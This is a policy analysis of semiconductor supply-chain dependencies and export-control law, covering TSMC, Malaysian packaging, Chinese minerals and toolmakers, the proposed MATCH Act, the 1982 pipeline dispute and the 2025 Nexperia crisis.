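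More than 90 per cent of TSMC's capacity was in Taiwan in late 2025. New factories abroad will reduce dependence on Taiwan only slowly. TSMC began installing equipment in its first Arizona factory in 2022 and reached volume production there in late 2024. It plans to start making 3-nanometre chips in Arizona in the second half of 2027. Even so, Tung expects Taiwan to hold about 85 per cent of TSMC's advanced capacity in 2030 and close to 80 per cent in 2036.

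Taiwan's position in packaging is stronger than its measured market share. Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute forecast that the island's share of packaging and testing would fall to 48.1 per cent in 2025, from between 55 and 58 per cent in the decade before 2022. These statistics rest mostly on the revenue of specialist packaging companies such as ASE, because foundries rarely publish their packaging revenue separately, so they largely omit TSMC's CoWoS, the packaging that most AI accelerators depend on. TSMC's target for CoWoS is 125,000 wafers a month. It began building a new packaging plant in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, in May 2024 and expects production there in 2028, so adding advanced packaging capacity can take nearly as long as building a fab.

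### Malaysia

Malaysia packages and tests chips for foreign manufacturers such as Intel and Infineon, and has its own packaging companies, including Inari and Unisem. Malaysian officials have long put the country's share of world packaging and testing at about 13 per cent. As a rough check, the Boston Consulting Group table puts China's 2022 share at 30 per cent, Taiwan's at 28 per cent, and the combined share of all countries outside the main chipmaking economies at 20 per cent. That 20 per cent also includes Singapore, the Philippines and Vietnam, so 13 per cent for Malaysia is possible but may be too high.

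Even a modest share can matter a great deal to particular customers. In August 2021, Covid outbreaks disrupted packaging plants in Malaysia, and carmakers including Ford had to stop some production for lack of parts. Other countries had packaging plants, but a packaging line must be set up for the specific chip, and carmakers want the chip to pass reliability tests again after its packaging moves. Other countries could therefore take over Malaysia's ordinary packaging work in a year or two, but would find it difficult to do so within a month.

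Malaysia's data-centre market is newer. It has grown fastest in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, partly because Singapore restricted new data centres from 2019 to 2022 and because Johor had more land and power. Operators could build their next sites in Thailand or Indonesia instead, so Malaysia has less leverage over them than its recent growth suggests. However, Malaysia's legal authority to enter the buildings and ask their owners for electricity bills, equipment lists and import papers would be hard for a monitoring system to replace.

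### China

China produces almost all of the world's newly extracted gallium, more than half of its germanium, and around nine-tenths of its refined rare earths. Gallium goes into radio and power chips, and germanium into optical parts and some fast transistors. The chip industry uses rare earths mainly in the magnets in its machines. ASML began preparing for restrictions on magnets in early 2024 and reported no material effect on its customers in 2025, although China tightened its rules that year.

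Replacing these supplies would be easier in the long run than the shares suggest, but may be harder in the short run. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and germanium often comes from zinc smelting. Other countries have both industries, and some of them produced gallium until low Chinese prices made it unprofitable. They could start again if somebody guaranteed the price, but building the plants would take years. The quantities are small enough for governments and companies to stockpile in the meantime, and China's restrictions on these minerals have given them a reason to do so.

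China is also a large producer of older kinds of chips. SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip together earned about 8.5 per cent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026. China had 24 per cent of the world's wafer fabrication capacity in 2022, more than any other economy. The capacity share is higher because older chips sell for less, and because it includes memory makers and foreign-owned fabs in China.

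A customer can usually find another source for one older chip. The OECD found that fabs making power chips, analogue chips and older processors tend to have mixed capabilities, whereas advanced processors and standard memory depend on a few highly specialised fabs. Replacing China's output of older chips in bulk would be much harder. TrendForce reported that heavy early buying by television and computer makers was already filling up some of the world's older production lines in 2026.

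Chinese packaging companies are growing faster than their Taiwanese competitors. Among the world's ten largest packaging companies, revenue at the four Chinese firms rose 14.3 per cent in 2024, while the combined revenue of the Taiwanese firms fell 1.1 per cent. The Chinese firms, led by JCET, now have 28.5 per cent of the top ten's revenue.

China is also an important customer for machine makers. Its fabs bought $10.99 billion of equipment in the first quarter of 2026, or 30 per cent of world sales. Customers in China accounted for 29.1 per cent of ASML's total sales in 2025, down from 36.1 per cent in 2024. Their share of machine sales, excluding servicing, was 33 per cent in 2025, and ASML expected it to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026, according to Caixin Global.

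Countries can be replaced as buyers as well as suppliers, and the AI boom has made buyers of chipmaking equipment easier to replace. South Korea and Taiwan together spent $17.7 billion on equipment in the first quarter of 2026, about a fifth more than a year earlier. Worldwide equipment sales reached $40.53 billion in the second quarter, 23 per cent more than a year earlier, according to SEMI (2026). If Chinese orders stopped, equipment makers would lose less now than they would have in 2024, at least while the boom lasts.

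### How far China has got with its own machines

China's progress has been uneven, and it has come furthest in process equipment, the machines that deposit films, etch patterns and clean wafers. Naura, China's largest equipment maker, was the world's seventh largest in the third quarter of 2025, with sales of $1.56 billion, 42 per cent more than in the previous quarter. In 2024, sales at both Naura and its smaller rival AMEC grew by more than half.

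These firms started from a low base, with a combined 2.7 per cent of the sales of the world's 20 largest equipment makers in 2023 and 3.5 per cent in 2024. Naura's sales in that strong third quarter equalled only about an eighth of what fabs in China spent on equipment in the next quarter. Chinese fabs can replace some foreign machines with domestic ones, but they still buy most of their equipment from abroad.

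China is further behind in lithography, and no Chinese lithography company was among the 20 largest equipment makers in 2024. In early 2025, Chinese engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine using components from older ASML machines. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025) summarises the Reuters investigation that revealed it. The government wanted the machine to produce working chips by 2028, but Reuters's sources thought 2030 was more realistic. By December 2025 the machine could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025).

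TechRepublic calls generating the light the hardest part of the technology. If so, China has made more progress than many people expected. But the light must then reflect off extremely precise mirrors, which ASML buys from a single German supplier. ASML introduced its current EUV platform in 2013 and shipped its first machine for high-volume production in 2018. Chinese engineers have the advantage of knowing the approach works and having ASML parts to study. Even so, if they produced a first working chip in 2028, they would probably still be some years from mass production.

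Domestic machines would also make China's output harder for outsiders to estimate. Foreign governments have export records for the machines their countries sell to China, but they may have no record of the machines China makes for its own fabs. Over time, Beijing could become the only government able to count China's chipmaking capacity.

### The United States

The United States is strongest in design. In 2022, American firms accounted for 65 per cent of the value added in designing processors and other logic chips, and 68 per cent of the value added in design software and licensed circuit blocks. The leading designers include Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm. Taiwan ranks second in chip design overall, mainly through companies such as MediaTek.

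Nvidia's accelerators are easier to replace than TSMC is, because Google, Amazon and Huawei also design AI chips. The main difficulty in switching is the software, which programmers have spent years writing and tuning for Nvidia's chips. A large AI company can redo that work, but a university laboratory may not be able to.

Design software is harder to do without. Designers of advanced chips rely heavily on Synopsys, Cadence and the software division of the German company Siemens, although TSMC lists 13 design-software partners. A team that changed tools would need to retrain its engineers and check that the new software worked with the foundry's process. Software also cannot be stockpiled like gallium, because a company can use its copy only while the licence lasts, and without updates the copy becomes less useful as foundries introduce new processes.

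American companies had 43.7 per cent of the top ten machine makers' sales in the third quarter of 2025. Applied Materials is strong in depositing films, Lam Research in etching and KLA in inspection. The first two compete with Tokyo Electron, the Dutch company ASM International and, increasingly, Naura and AMEC. KLA's machines have fewer good alternatives, and it is difficult to improve a process without seeing its defects. A fab that replaced any of these machines would also need to qualify each new one for the steps it performed, and making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps.

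The country is less self-sufficient in the later stages. It had about 10 per cent of the world's wafer fabrication in 2022 and 3 per cent of packaging and testing, measured by factory location.

### Suppliers outside the six

The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is ASML's only supplier of lenses, mirrors and other critical optical parts. ASML says that Zeiss's capacity limits how many lithography machines it can build, and that if Zeiss's supply were interrupted for long enough, ASML would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business. The Dutch chokepoint therefore depends on a second one in Germany. A six-country system could still track finished machines leaving the Netherlands, but it could not independently check how many sets of optics Zeiss had made, or whether any had gone to a buyer other than ASML.

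Industrial gases matter mostly for early warning of shortages. The United States, one of the six, is the world's largest helium producer, so it would have good records of a large part of the supply. The other major producers are Qatar, Algeria and Russia. The 2026 shutdown was public from the start, but outsiders could only guess how much helium chipmakers held, and South Korea, which seemed most at risk, is not one of the six.

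South Korea is the most serious omission, mainly because accelerators such as the Rubin depend on high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK hynix. The third supplier is the American company Micron, which uses Taiwan as a core production base. According to Tung, Micron planned to raise its monthly capacity from about 55,000 wafers in 2025 to 85,000 in 2026. That makes it an alternative for some customers, but it could not replace both Korean firms.

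Without South Korea's records, the six governments would see Korean memory only when it entered one of their countries. They would not know how much the factories had made, how much remained in storage, or how much had gone elsewhere. They could also miss entire accelerators, because Samsung is the world's second-largest foundry as well as a memory maker, and it manufactures AI chips for Korean designers such as Rebellions. These chips can be designed, made, fitted with Samsung memory and installed in a data centre without leaving South Korea.

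## How far one government's export law reaches

An AI chip that Samsung makes in South Korea for a Korean designer may need an American licence before anyone can sell it to China, even if the chip has never been in the United States. Washington claims this authority because engineers designed the chip with American software and Samsung made it partly with American machines. None of America's allies has a meaningful equivalent to this rule, according to CSIS, although China has recently given itself some power over goods outside its borders.

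### Three ways to bring a foreign product under American law

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes and enforces, cover any product that meets at least one of three tests. BIS has authority only over covered products, and exporting them does not always require a licence.

The simplest test is American origin. Goods made in the United States remain under the regulations wherever they go. If a Dutch company buys a laser in California and resells it in Shanghai, it has to follow American rules as well as Dutch ones.

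The second test measures how much of a foreign product's value comes from American parts. The regulations ignore a small share, which lawyers call *de minimis* content. The usual limit is 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for goods going to countries under sanctions, according to a newsletter article, *Decoding the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR)* by ishanvnagpal. The calculation is:

American share (%) = value of controlled American parts ÷ value of the finished product × 100

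"Controlled" parts would need an American licence if someone shipped them separately to the same destination. BIS values them at the market price in the country that makes the finished product. It does not count technology or source code used to design or produce the goods, so a chip designed entirely with American software can have an American share of zero.

The foreign direct product rule covers much of what this calculation leaves out. It applies to foreign goods that are the "direct product" of specified American technology or software. It also applies to goods made in a foreign factory if the factory, or a major piece of equipment in it, is such a product. TSMC's fabs use American machines for etching and inspection, so their chips can fall under the rule even if they contain no American parts.

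Timewell (2026), a Japanese company that publishes guidance for exporters, counted 11 versions of the foreign direct product rule in October 2026. Each version applies only to a particular combination of product, destination, user or use (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, 2024). BIS wrote two versions in 2022 for advanced chips and supercomputers, because factories outside the United States made many of the chips it wanted to keep from China. In December 2024 it extended the rule to chipmaking machines.

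Some of these rules also depend on what the exporter knows. According to a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summary, for example, one rule on chipmaking machines applies when the exporter knows that the machines will end up in the equipment of certain listed companies. The regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and BIS publishes warning signs that sellers should look for, including eight added in 2024. No customs form shows what software a chip was designed with, so BIS relies mostly on companies to work out whether their own goods are covered.

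### A Dutch machine bound for China

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, so the practical question is how American law treats its DUV machines. Suppose a Chinese fab orders an immersion DUV machine. ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands, so it is not of American origin. If it costs €60 million and contains €9 million of controlled American parts (both figures are invented), its American share is 15 per cent, which is below the usual limit.

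In October 2023, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the limit at zero for certain immersion machines bound for advanced Chinese fabs, so that one controlled American part was enough to bring a machine under American law. It exempted machines from countries that had put them on their own control lists. BIS's current *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content* notes that Japan did so on 23 July 2023. In September 2024 the Netherlands added to its list two ASML models covered by the American rule, the 1970i and 1980i. ASML then began applying to The Hague instead of Washington for export licences for them.

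The foreign direct product rule has the widest reach of the three tests. Under the December 2024 version, a machine can meet this test because of the chips inside it, and chips count if their makers used American equipment. CSIS concludes that this covers effectively every chip on earth. An ASML machine contains many chips, so it would easily meet the test.

ASML still does not need an American licence under that version, because BIS exempted shipments from a group of countries that includes Japan and the Netherlands. The exemption does not cover Malaysia, where the American company Lam Research has its largest factory, or Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. The United States could require a licence for the Dutch machine but has so far chosen not to. BIS can withdraw the exemption by amending a regulation, which gives the Dutch government a strong reason to keep its own controls close to the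 American ones.

### What the other governments can control

Most allied export laws grew out of international agreements to stop the spread of weapons. Their lists of controlled goods come largely from those agreements, though governments can usually add their own items. CSIS therefore attributes the gaps between American and allied controls only partly to missing legal powers, and also to the allies' willingness to act and their capacity to enforce the rules.

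| Government | Main law | What it controls beyond the international lists | Restrictions on named companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Advanced chips, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines, including many made abroad | Entity List, which includes Huawei, SMIC and the memory maker YMTC |
| Netherlands | EU dual-use regulation of 2021, with a Dutch regulation of 2023 | Certain chipmaking machines leaving the Netherlands | None under export law; the EU would have to use sanctions |
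| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 | 23 types of chipmaking equipment leaving Japan | Only firms linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses |
| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act | Some advanced chip technology bound for China | Its own list, which has included Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 |
| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act 2010 | High-performance AI chips of American origin | Lists based mainly on United Nations sanctions |

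The EU keeps a common control list but cannot oblige its members to restrict chip technology that is not on it. Article 9 of the EU regulation lets each member state control additional goods for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Dutch government relied on it for its 2023 regulation. The Dutch government can therefore refuse to let ASML send a listed machine to SMIC. It has no simple way to require a licence for every unlisted part or tool sent to SMIC, whereas BIS can do so by putting a company on the Entity List.

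Dutch and Japanese officials also have to single out China indirectly. Japan's list of 23 types of equipment applies to all destinations, but exporters get simpler licences for about 40 friendly countries and must apply case by case for China. Much of the policy depends on those individual decisions, which the ministry does not publish, so two governments with identical lists could approve exports of very different numbers of machines.

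Taiwan has moved closest to the American model. When CSIS compared the laws, no ally had publicly restricted exports to Chinese AI and chip firms by name, but Taiwan did so a few months later. At the other end of the supply chain, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring permits in July 2025 to export or tranship American AI chips, and told companies to give at least 30 days' notice. This gives Malaysia a record of chips that leave the country openly, but it would not cover chips that a Chinese customer rents in Johor.

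American and allied controls differ most on servicing. Since October 2022, American citizens and companies have needed a licence for any activity that supports advanced chip production in China, even when no American goods are involved. Allied governments generally do not control their citizens' activities in this way. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Netherlands and Japan let their companies service machines in Chinese fabs even if the same machines could not be sold there today. American toolmakers cannot service their machines in advanced Chinese fabs.

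### The arrangement of 2023

The United States introduced its October 2022 controls before its allies had agreed to match them. An American official told Reuters at the time that the controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". In January 2023, officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly reached an agreement. Japan's new controls took effect that July, and the Netherlands' in September. Both governments presented the measures as their own decisions, and neither named China as the target.

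The three governments have never published the terms. China filed a complaint against the American controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022. At a WTO meeting in April 2023, its delegates asked the three countries whether they had made an agreement and said they should disclose it to the other members. WTO rules generally require governments to publish agreements that affect trade policy, but a government may withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, so China had little means of forcing an answer.

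The secrecy still causes trouble, including among the allies. American lawmakers complain that the Netherlands and Japan have not kept pace, while the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, says existing rules and agreements make new American legislation unnecessary. Outsiders can compare the published control lists but cannot check what anyone promised about servicing.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives proposed the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act. The bill would give allied countries that make key chipmaking machines, in practice mainly the Netherlands and Japan, 150 days to match American controls.

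Within 60 days of the MATCH Act becoming law, the responsible American agencies would list the machines and Chinese facilities it covers. They would also ask allied governments to stop sending those machines to China and to require licences for supplying or servicing equipment in the listed facilities. The allies would have to refuse those licences as a matter of policy. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) names the owners of the facilities as SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Plants in China that American or allied companies control would be exempt from the country-wide ban.

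On day 150 the agencies would have to certify to Congress that every ally had complied, or name those that had not. They could delay this once by up to 90 days if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps". For any country they named, they would then have to impose American controls on its machines and refuse licences for servicing.

The bill gives Washington two ways to block sales of foreign-made machines. It could claim authority over any machine with American content, however little. Or it could restrict how American components are used. For example, it could allow Cymer, ASML's Californian subsidiary, to sell lasers only for machines that would not go to China. That would block the sale of the finished machine to China without Washington claiming authority over the machine itself.

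BIS could lift the controls once an ally adopted its own, and would have 60 days to restore them if the ally backtracked. ChinaTalk describes the controls as almost permanent because a later president could not simply withdraw them, but the House bill as introduced would expire after five years.

Michael Baumgartner, the Republican who introduced the bill in the House, offered a milder version later in April. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) allows 240 days instead of 150 and replaces the policy of refusing licences with a presumption of refusal, which leaves officials some room for exceptions. News reports in November still gave the deadline as 150 days.

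In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act and two other measures on China to the annual defence bill, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a measure attached to it is much more likely to pass than a standalone bill. The proposal gained support in the autumn amid controversy over possible smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. But Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought it was too broad and might have to wait, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

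That report appeared on 8 December 2026. Later that day, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which included the MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who supports the proposal, said lawmakers had softened it but that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy now. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) do not say in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* whether the 150-day deadline and the servicing ban survived. As of 9 December, Congress had not voted on the bill, but ABC News reported in *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) that a vote could come that week.

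### The sponsors' case and the Dutch objection

The sponsors argue that the present controls have two gaps. Chinese firms can use subsidiaries and front companies to get around restrictions on named buyers, and Dutch and Japanese competitors can take orders that American companies have to turn down. McGuire says in the sponsors' announcement that chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China, Japan's second largest and the United States' third largest.

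The second complaint is most convincing for servicing, where American rules forbid work that allied rules allow. But the sums may be smaller than its supporters suggest. ChinaTalk puts revenue from servicing in China at up to 25 per cent of an allied company's income. That cannot be right for ASML, because servicing and upgrades worldwide brought in only about a quarter of its 2025 sales.

The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington making the decision. Its foreign ministry says each country should set its own export rules and has called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the bill went "way too far". If Congress passed it, he would ask the American administration not to enforce it, according to Stan (2026) in *Dutch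 minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*.

The research firm Morningstar estimated that the bill could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales in China, though it thought ASML could make most of those sales to other customers instead. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that limits on sales would push Chinese toolmakers to develop their own machines faster. He has an interest in saying so, but the effect is plausible because China supports its own equipment makers.

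Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter make a broader case against the bill in CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. They point out that CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML's machines, so a sudden ban could cut the supply of memory chips during a shortage. They also doubt that BIS still has the people to negotiate such detailed controls, because many of its experienced staff have left. In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan both controlled goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on dual-use exports, so Benson and Linafelter's claim that the two countries cannot do this is wrong, or at least too strong.

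### Would a servicing ban work?

Chipmaking machines need constant attention, so ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff at customers' fabs to calibrate them, replace worn parts and deal with breakdowns. According to ChinaTalk, some experts think that if this support stopped, China's most advanced fabs would have no working foreign machines within a year.

The article itself is more skeptical. Most of the engineers who do this work in China are Chinese, and some work for local subcontractors. If ASML withdrew, Chinese fabs could hire many of them. The fabs would lose access to the specialists ASML sends from abroad and probably to new software, so difficult repairs would take longer. But a ban on servicing by foreign companies would leave much of the everyday expertise in China.

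Parts would be harder to replace. An immersion machine prints with an ultraviolet laser that wears out, and the main suppliers are Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton. A laser made in California is of American origin, so BIS can already control where it goes. To stop shipments of a laser made in Japan, the US government would need the Japanese government's help or would have to claim authority under the foreign direct product rule. Chinese fabs could also try domestic lasers from Beijing RSLaser, or buy copies of foreign parts from unauthorised dealers.

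The effect would differ by type of machine, since China's own toolmakers are much further along in etching and deposition than in lithography. A strict ban on parts would probably reduce the output of China's advanced fabs gradually, as machines wore out or repairs took longer. A ban on engineers' visits alone might have little effect.

### The pipeline dispute of 1982

The United States has tried before to overrule its allies on exports. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, the Reagan administration barred American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. In June 1982, with little consultation, it extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that built equipment under American licences.

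European governments told the companies to carry on. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Texan firm, to deliver its compressors, and Washington retaliated by cutting the subsidiary off from American goods and technology. Reagan lifted the sanctions that November, having failed to stop the pipeline.

In September 1982 a court in The Hague also rejected the American claim. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of another Texan company, had refused to deliver instruments that a French buyer meant to send to the Soviet Union. The court found that international law gave the United States no authority over the sale, and ordered the company to deliver. A Dutch company facing conflicting demands from the two governments today could cite that ruling, but the ruling would not protect it from penalties in the United States.

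ChinaTalk argues that the present dispute differs from the pipeline dispute in important ways. Washington has been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese for years, and the MATCH Act mainly threatens the sales of particular companies, whereas Western European governments considered the pipeline vital to their energy supply. ChinaTalk also argues that both allies have quietly accepted the foreign direct product rule as a way to stop smuggling through other countries. But accepting American help against smugglers is quite different from accepting American control over sales that their own governments allow.

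Washington had more success in a more recent case. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU forbade European companies to comply with them. Many large companies left Iran anyway, because they valued the American market more than the Iranian one. ASML's choice between the American and Chinese markets would be less clear-cut. It earned more in China than in the United States in 2025, according to CSIS, but its machines depend on American parts such as Cymer's lasers.

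### What Washington can do without consent

The United States can stop American parts and staff from reaching a foreign company, fine it, or seize its assets in the United States, all without the agreement of the company's government. The threat of these penalties is enough to make most companies comply. It is less credible against ASML, because TSMC, Intel and Samsung all need its machines, and cutting ASML off from American technology would soon hurt the production of Nvidia's chips.

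American law can discourage a sale that the Dutch government permits, but American officials cannot order Dutch customs to stop a shipment, and they have no right to search ASML's offices or open a Dutch licence file. Without Dutch help, they would have to learn whether a forbidden sale took place from the company itself, an informant or intelligence. The Netherlands can also refuse to enforce American penalties on its own territory.

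Forcing ASML to stop servicing its machines in China could reduce what outsiders know about Chinese chip production. ASML's engineers see how many machines a Chinese fab is running and how hard it uses them, and their service records are among the few detailed accounts of Chinese capacity outside China. Without their visits, later estimates of China's chip output would have to rely more on old export records and on whatever Beijing chose to declare.

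## What happened when governments acted alone

In the autumn of 2025, the United States, the Netherlands and China each took measures affecting the chip supply chain without the others' agreement, and within eight weeks all three had suspended at least part of those measures. On 29 September, Washington published a rule extending its export restrictions to companies owned by firms on the Entity List. The next day, the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories on 4 October and announced new rare-earth controls on 9 October. By the end of the month, Honda had stopped production at a car plant in Mexico because it lacked chips.

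### Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips such as transistors and diodes, which carmakers use in large numbers to switch and protect circuits. It held only 9.8 per cent of its markets in 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). It makes wafers in Hamburg and Manchester and packages chips in China, Malaysia and the Philippines. Before the dispute, about 70 per cent of its shipments came from one packaging plant in Dongguan, southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. A chip could therefore start in Germany, get its casing in China and return to a German car-parts maker.

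The Chinese company Wingtech bought a majority of Nexperia in 2019. In *Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn* (2025), Vincent Karremans, then the Dutch economics minister, gave parliament a timeline of his intervention at the company. On 18 September 2025 his ministry received the first reports that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving money, technology and know-how to a foreign company he controlled. The reports also described advanced plans to close or shrink the European sites. On 25 September Karremans decided in principle to intervene, and on 30 September he issued his order.

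The Dutch government used a 1952 law that had never been applied before, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch MPs show more understanding for Nexperia intervention* (2025). It barred Nexperia and its 30 entities worldwide from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year. Separately, other Nexperia directors took Zhang to a company court in Amsterdam, which suspended him and put all but one of the company's shares under an administrator.

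China's measure of 4 October was formally a licence requirement for all Nexperia products, as Karremans insisted in *Vragen van de leden Kouwenhouven en Saris* (Kouwenhouven, Saris and Karremans, 2025), a set of written answers to parliament. In practice, deliveries of the chips stopped. Later that month, Nexperia's Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to its Chinese plants, which left the Chinese half of the company with little to package and the European half unable to package its wafers in the usual place.

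Honda expected the chip shortage to cost it ¥150 billion (roughly $1 billion) in the year to March 2026 and to cut its North American sales by about 110,000 vehicles, SemiMedia reported. Honda blamed its reliance on a single supplier for some parts, according to World Auto Forum's *Honda cuts annual operating profit outlook on EV cost hit*. Nissan set aside ¥25 billion for supply risks, partly because of Nexperia (LexisNexis). In Germany, parts suppliers prepared to cut working hours, and Bosch warned of temporary changes to production at some plants (Claims Journal, 2025).

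Forecasts for Europe were worse than anything these companies reported. The National (2025) cited analysts at Deutsche Bank who expected German car production to fall by 10 per cent, or 30 per cent in the worst case. Exports resumed before this forecast could be tested. The same article reported that Nexperia supplied 49 per cent of the European car industry, but it is unclear whether this is a share of customers or of chips.

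### What the Dutch government misjudged

Karremans told parliament that officials had considered various scenarios beforehand and had written the order so that it would not affect normal production or exports. The ministry's announcement, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (Dutch government, 2025), also said that regular production could continue. The order did not disrupt the production and exports that the Dutch government controlled, but most of the chips were shipped from Dongguan, where Beijing decided what could be exported.

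The Dutch government almost certainly knew about the Dongguan plant. It had been talking to Chinese officials since July 2025 because some of the options it was considering for Nexperia needed their consent. China imposed its measure four days after the order, and the government seems to have underestimated how quickly China would act and how soon carmakers would be affected.

Carmakers would have struggled to warn the minister even if he had asked them. They mostly buy complete components from firms such as Bosch and Continental, which buy smaller components from other suppliers. Treiß (2025), in *Automotive industry warns of production disruptions amid semiconductor crisis*, reported that these layers made it hard to judge the scale of the shortage even after it had begun. Data on where Nexperia packaged each type of chip and how many weeks' stock its customers held would have helped, and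 neither is especially sensitive.

### How the two halves separated

The governments backed down in turn. Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and Washington agreed to suspend its affiliates rule for a year. According to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, China lifted its restrictions on the Dongguan plant's exports on 9 November, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. In *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Dutch government presented the suspension as a constructive step in response to Chinese goodwill, but Bruegel attributes it to enormous Chinese pressure.

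The supply chain did not recover when the legal measures ended, because the two halves of the company were still not cooperating. China's pressure on the Dutch company led to shutdowns at car factories in China. Honda planned to temporarily close three factories there from 29 December 2025 and to suspend production at several sites in Japan the following week, according to 3DTested's *Honda to temporarily shut down factories in China and Japan*.

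Since then, each half has been building the part it lost. Nexperia's Chinese business bought wafers from domestic suppliers and switched to 12-inch wafers, which yield more than twice as many chips as 8-inch ones. Its chief executive, John Chang, said in August 2026 that chip production was nearly 100 per cent local and that the business had shipped more than 40 billion chips in 11 months (任, 2026, *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp*). That article comes from Chinese state media, and the claim about local production looks premature, because a month later the head of the Chinese business told Yicai that Dongguan was still recovering and that the three main product lines would have a fully domestic supply chain by the end of the year.

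The shipment figure also suggests an incomplete recovery. Nexperia used to advertise shipments of more than 100 billion chips a year. If 70 per cent of them came from Dongguan, 40 billion in 11 months is about 60 per cent of Dongguan's old rate.

The Dutch side of Nexperia had revenue of $389 million in the third quarter of 2026, 9.3 per cent more than in the second, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). Its quarterly revenue averaged about $515 million in 2024, when it still had the Chinese plants. It also booked one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025 after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries. Wingtech's revenue fell by 94 per cent in the first half of 2026, and it lost 406 million yuan (about $60 million), according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). Much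 of the fall in revenue probably reflects overseas sales that Wingtech could no longer count as its own.

The dispute is now mostly in the courts. Nexperia is suing Wingtech, Zhang and Nexperia's former Chinese business for an estimated $2 billion (Evertiq, 2026, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*). On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims it had brought in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times, 2026, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*). The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia are looking for investors who might buy a stake (Evertiq, 2026, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*).

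### The American affiliates rule

Nexperia was also a target of American policy. BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, but Nexperia was a separate company and could still buy American goods freely. US officials reportedly told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would face American restrictions unless it replaced Zhang and separated itself further from Wingtech, according to Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025). Karremans denies that the Americans had any part in his decision and says his government's earlier talks with them were mainly about how the affiliates rule could harm Nexperia.

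The rule automatically applies Entity List restrictions to any company that is at least 50 per cent owned by listed firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains that stakes held by different listed firms are added together, and that indirect ownership counts. For example, a company is covered if one listed firm owns 30 per cent of it and another owns 20 per cent. If a listed firm owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C, then C is also covered, although the listed firm's economic interest in C is only a quarter (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25).

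This closes the loophole of setting up a new subsidiary, but it makes it harder to know which firms are covered. BIS can name the listed firms, but their affiliates change whenever somebody buys or sells shares. An exporter in Texas has to find out who owns its customer in Shenzhen, and who owns the owners. The best records are in China, and a listed firm can hide the size of its stake by holding 49 per cent openly and the rest through an associate.

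BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would result in 245 fewer licence applications, which seems very few for a rule that covers the affiliates of every company on the list. Perhaps most sellers would drop an affected customer instead of applying for a licence they expected BIS to refuse. If so, the number of applications is a poor measure of how much trade the rule would stop.

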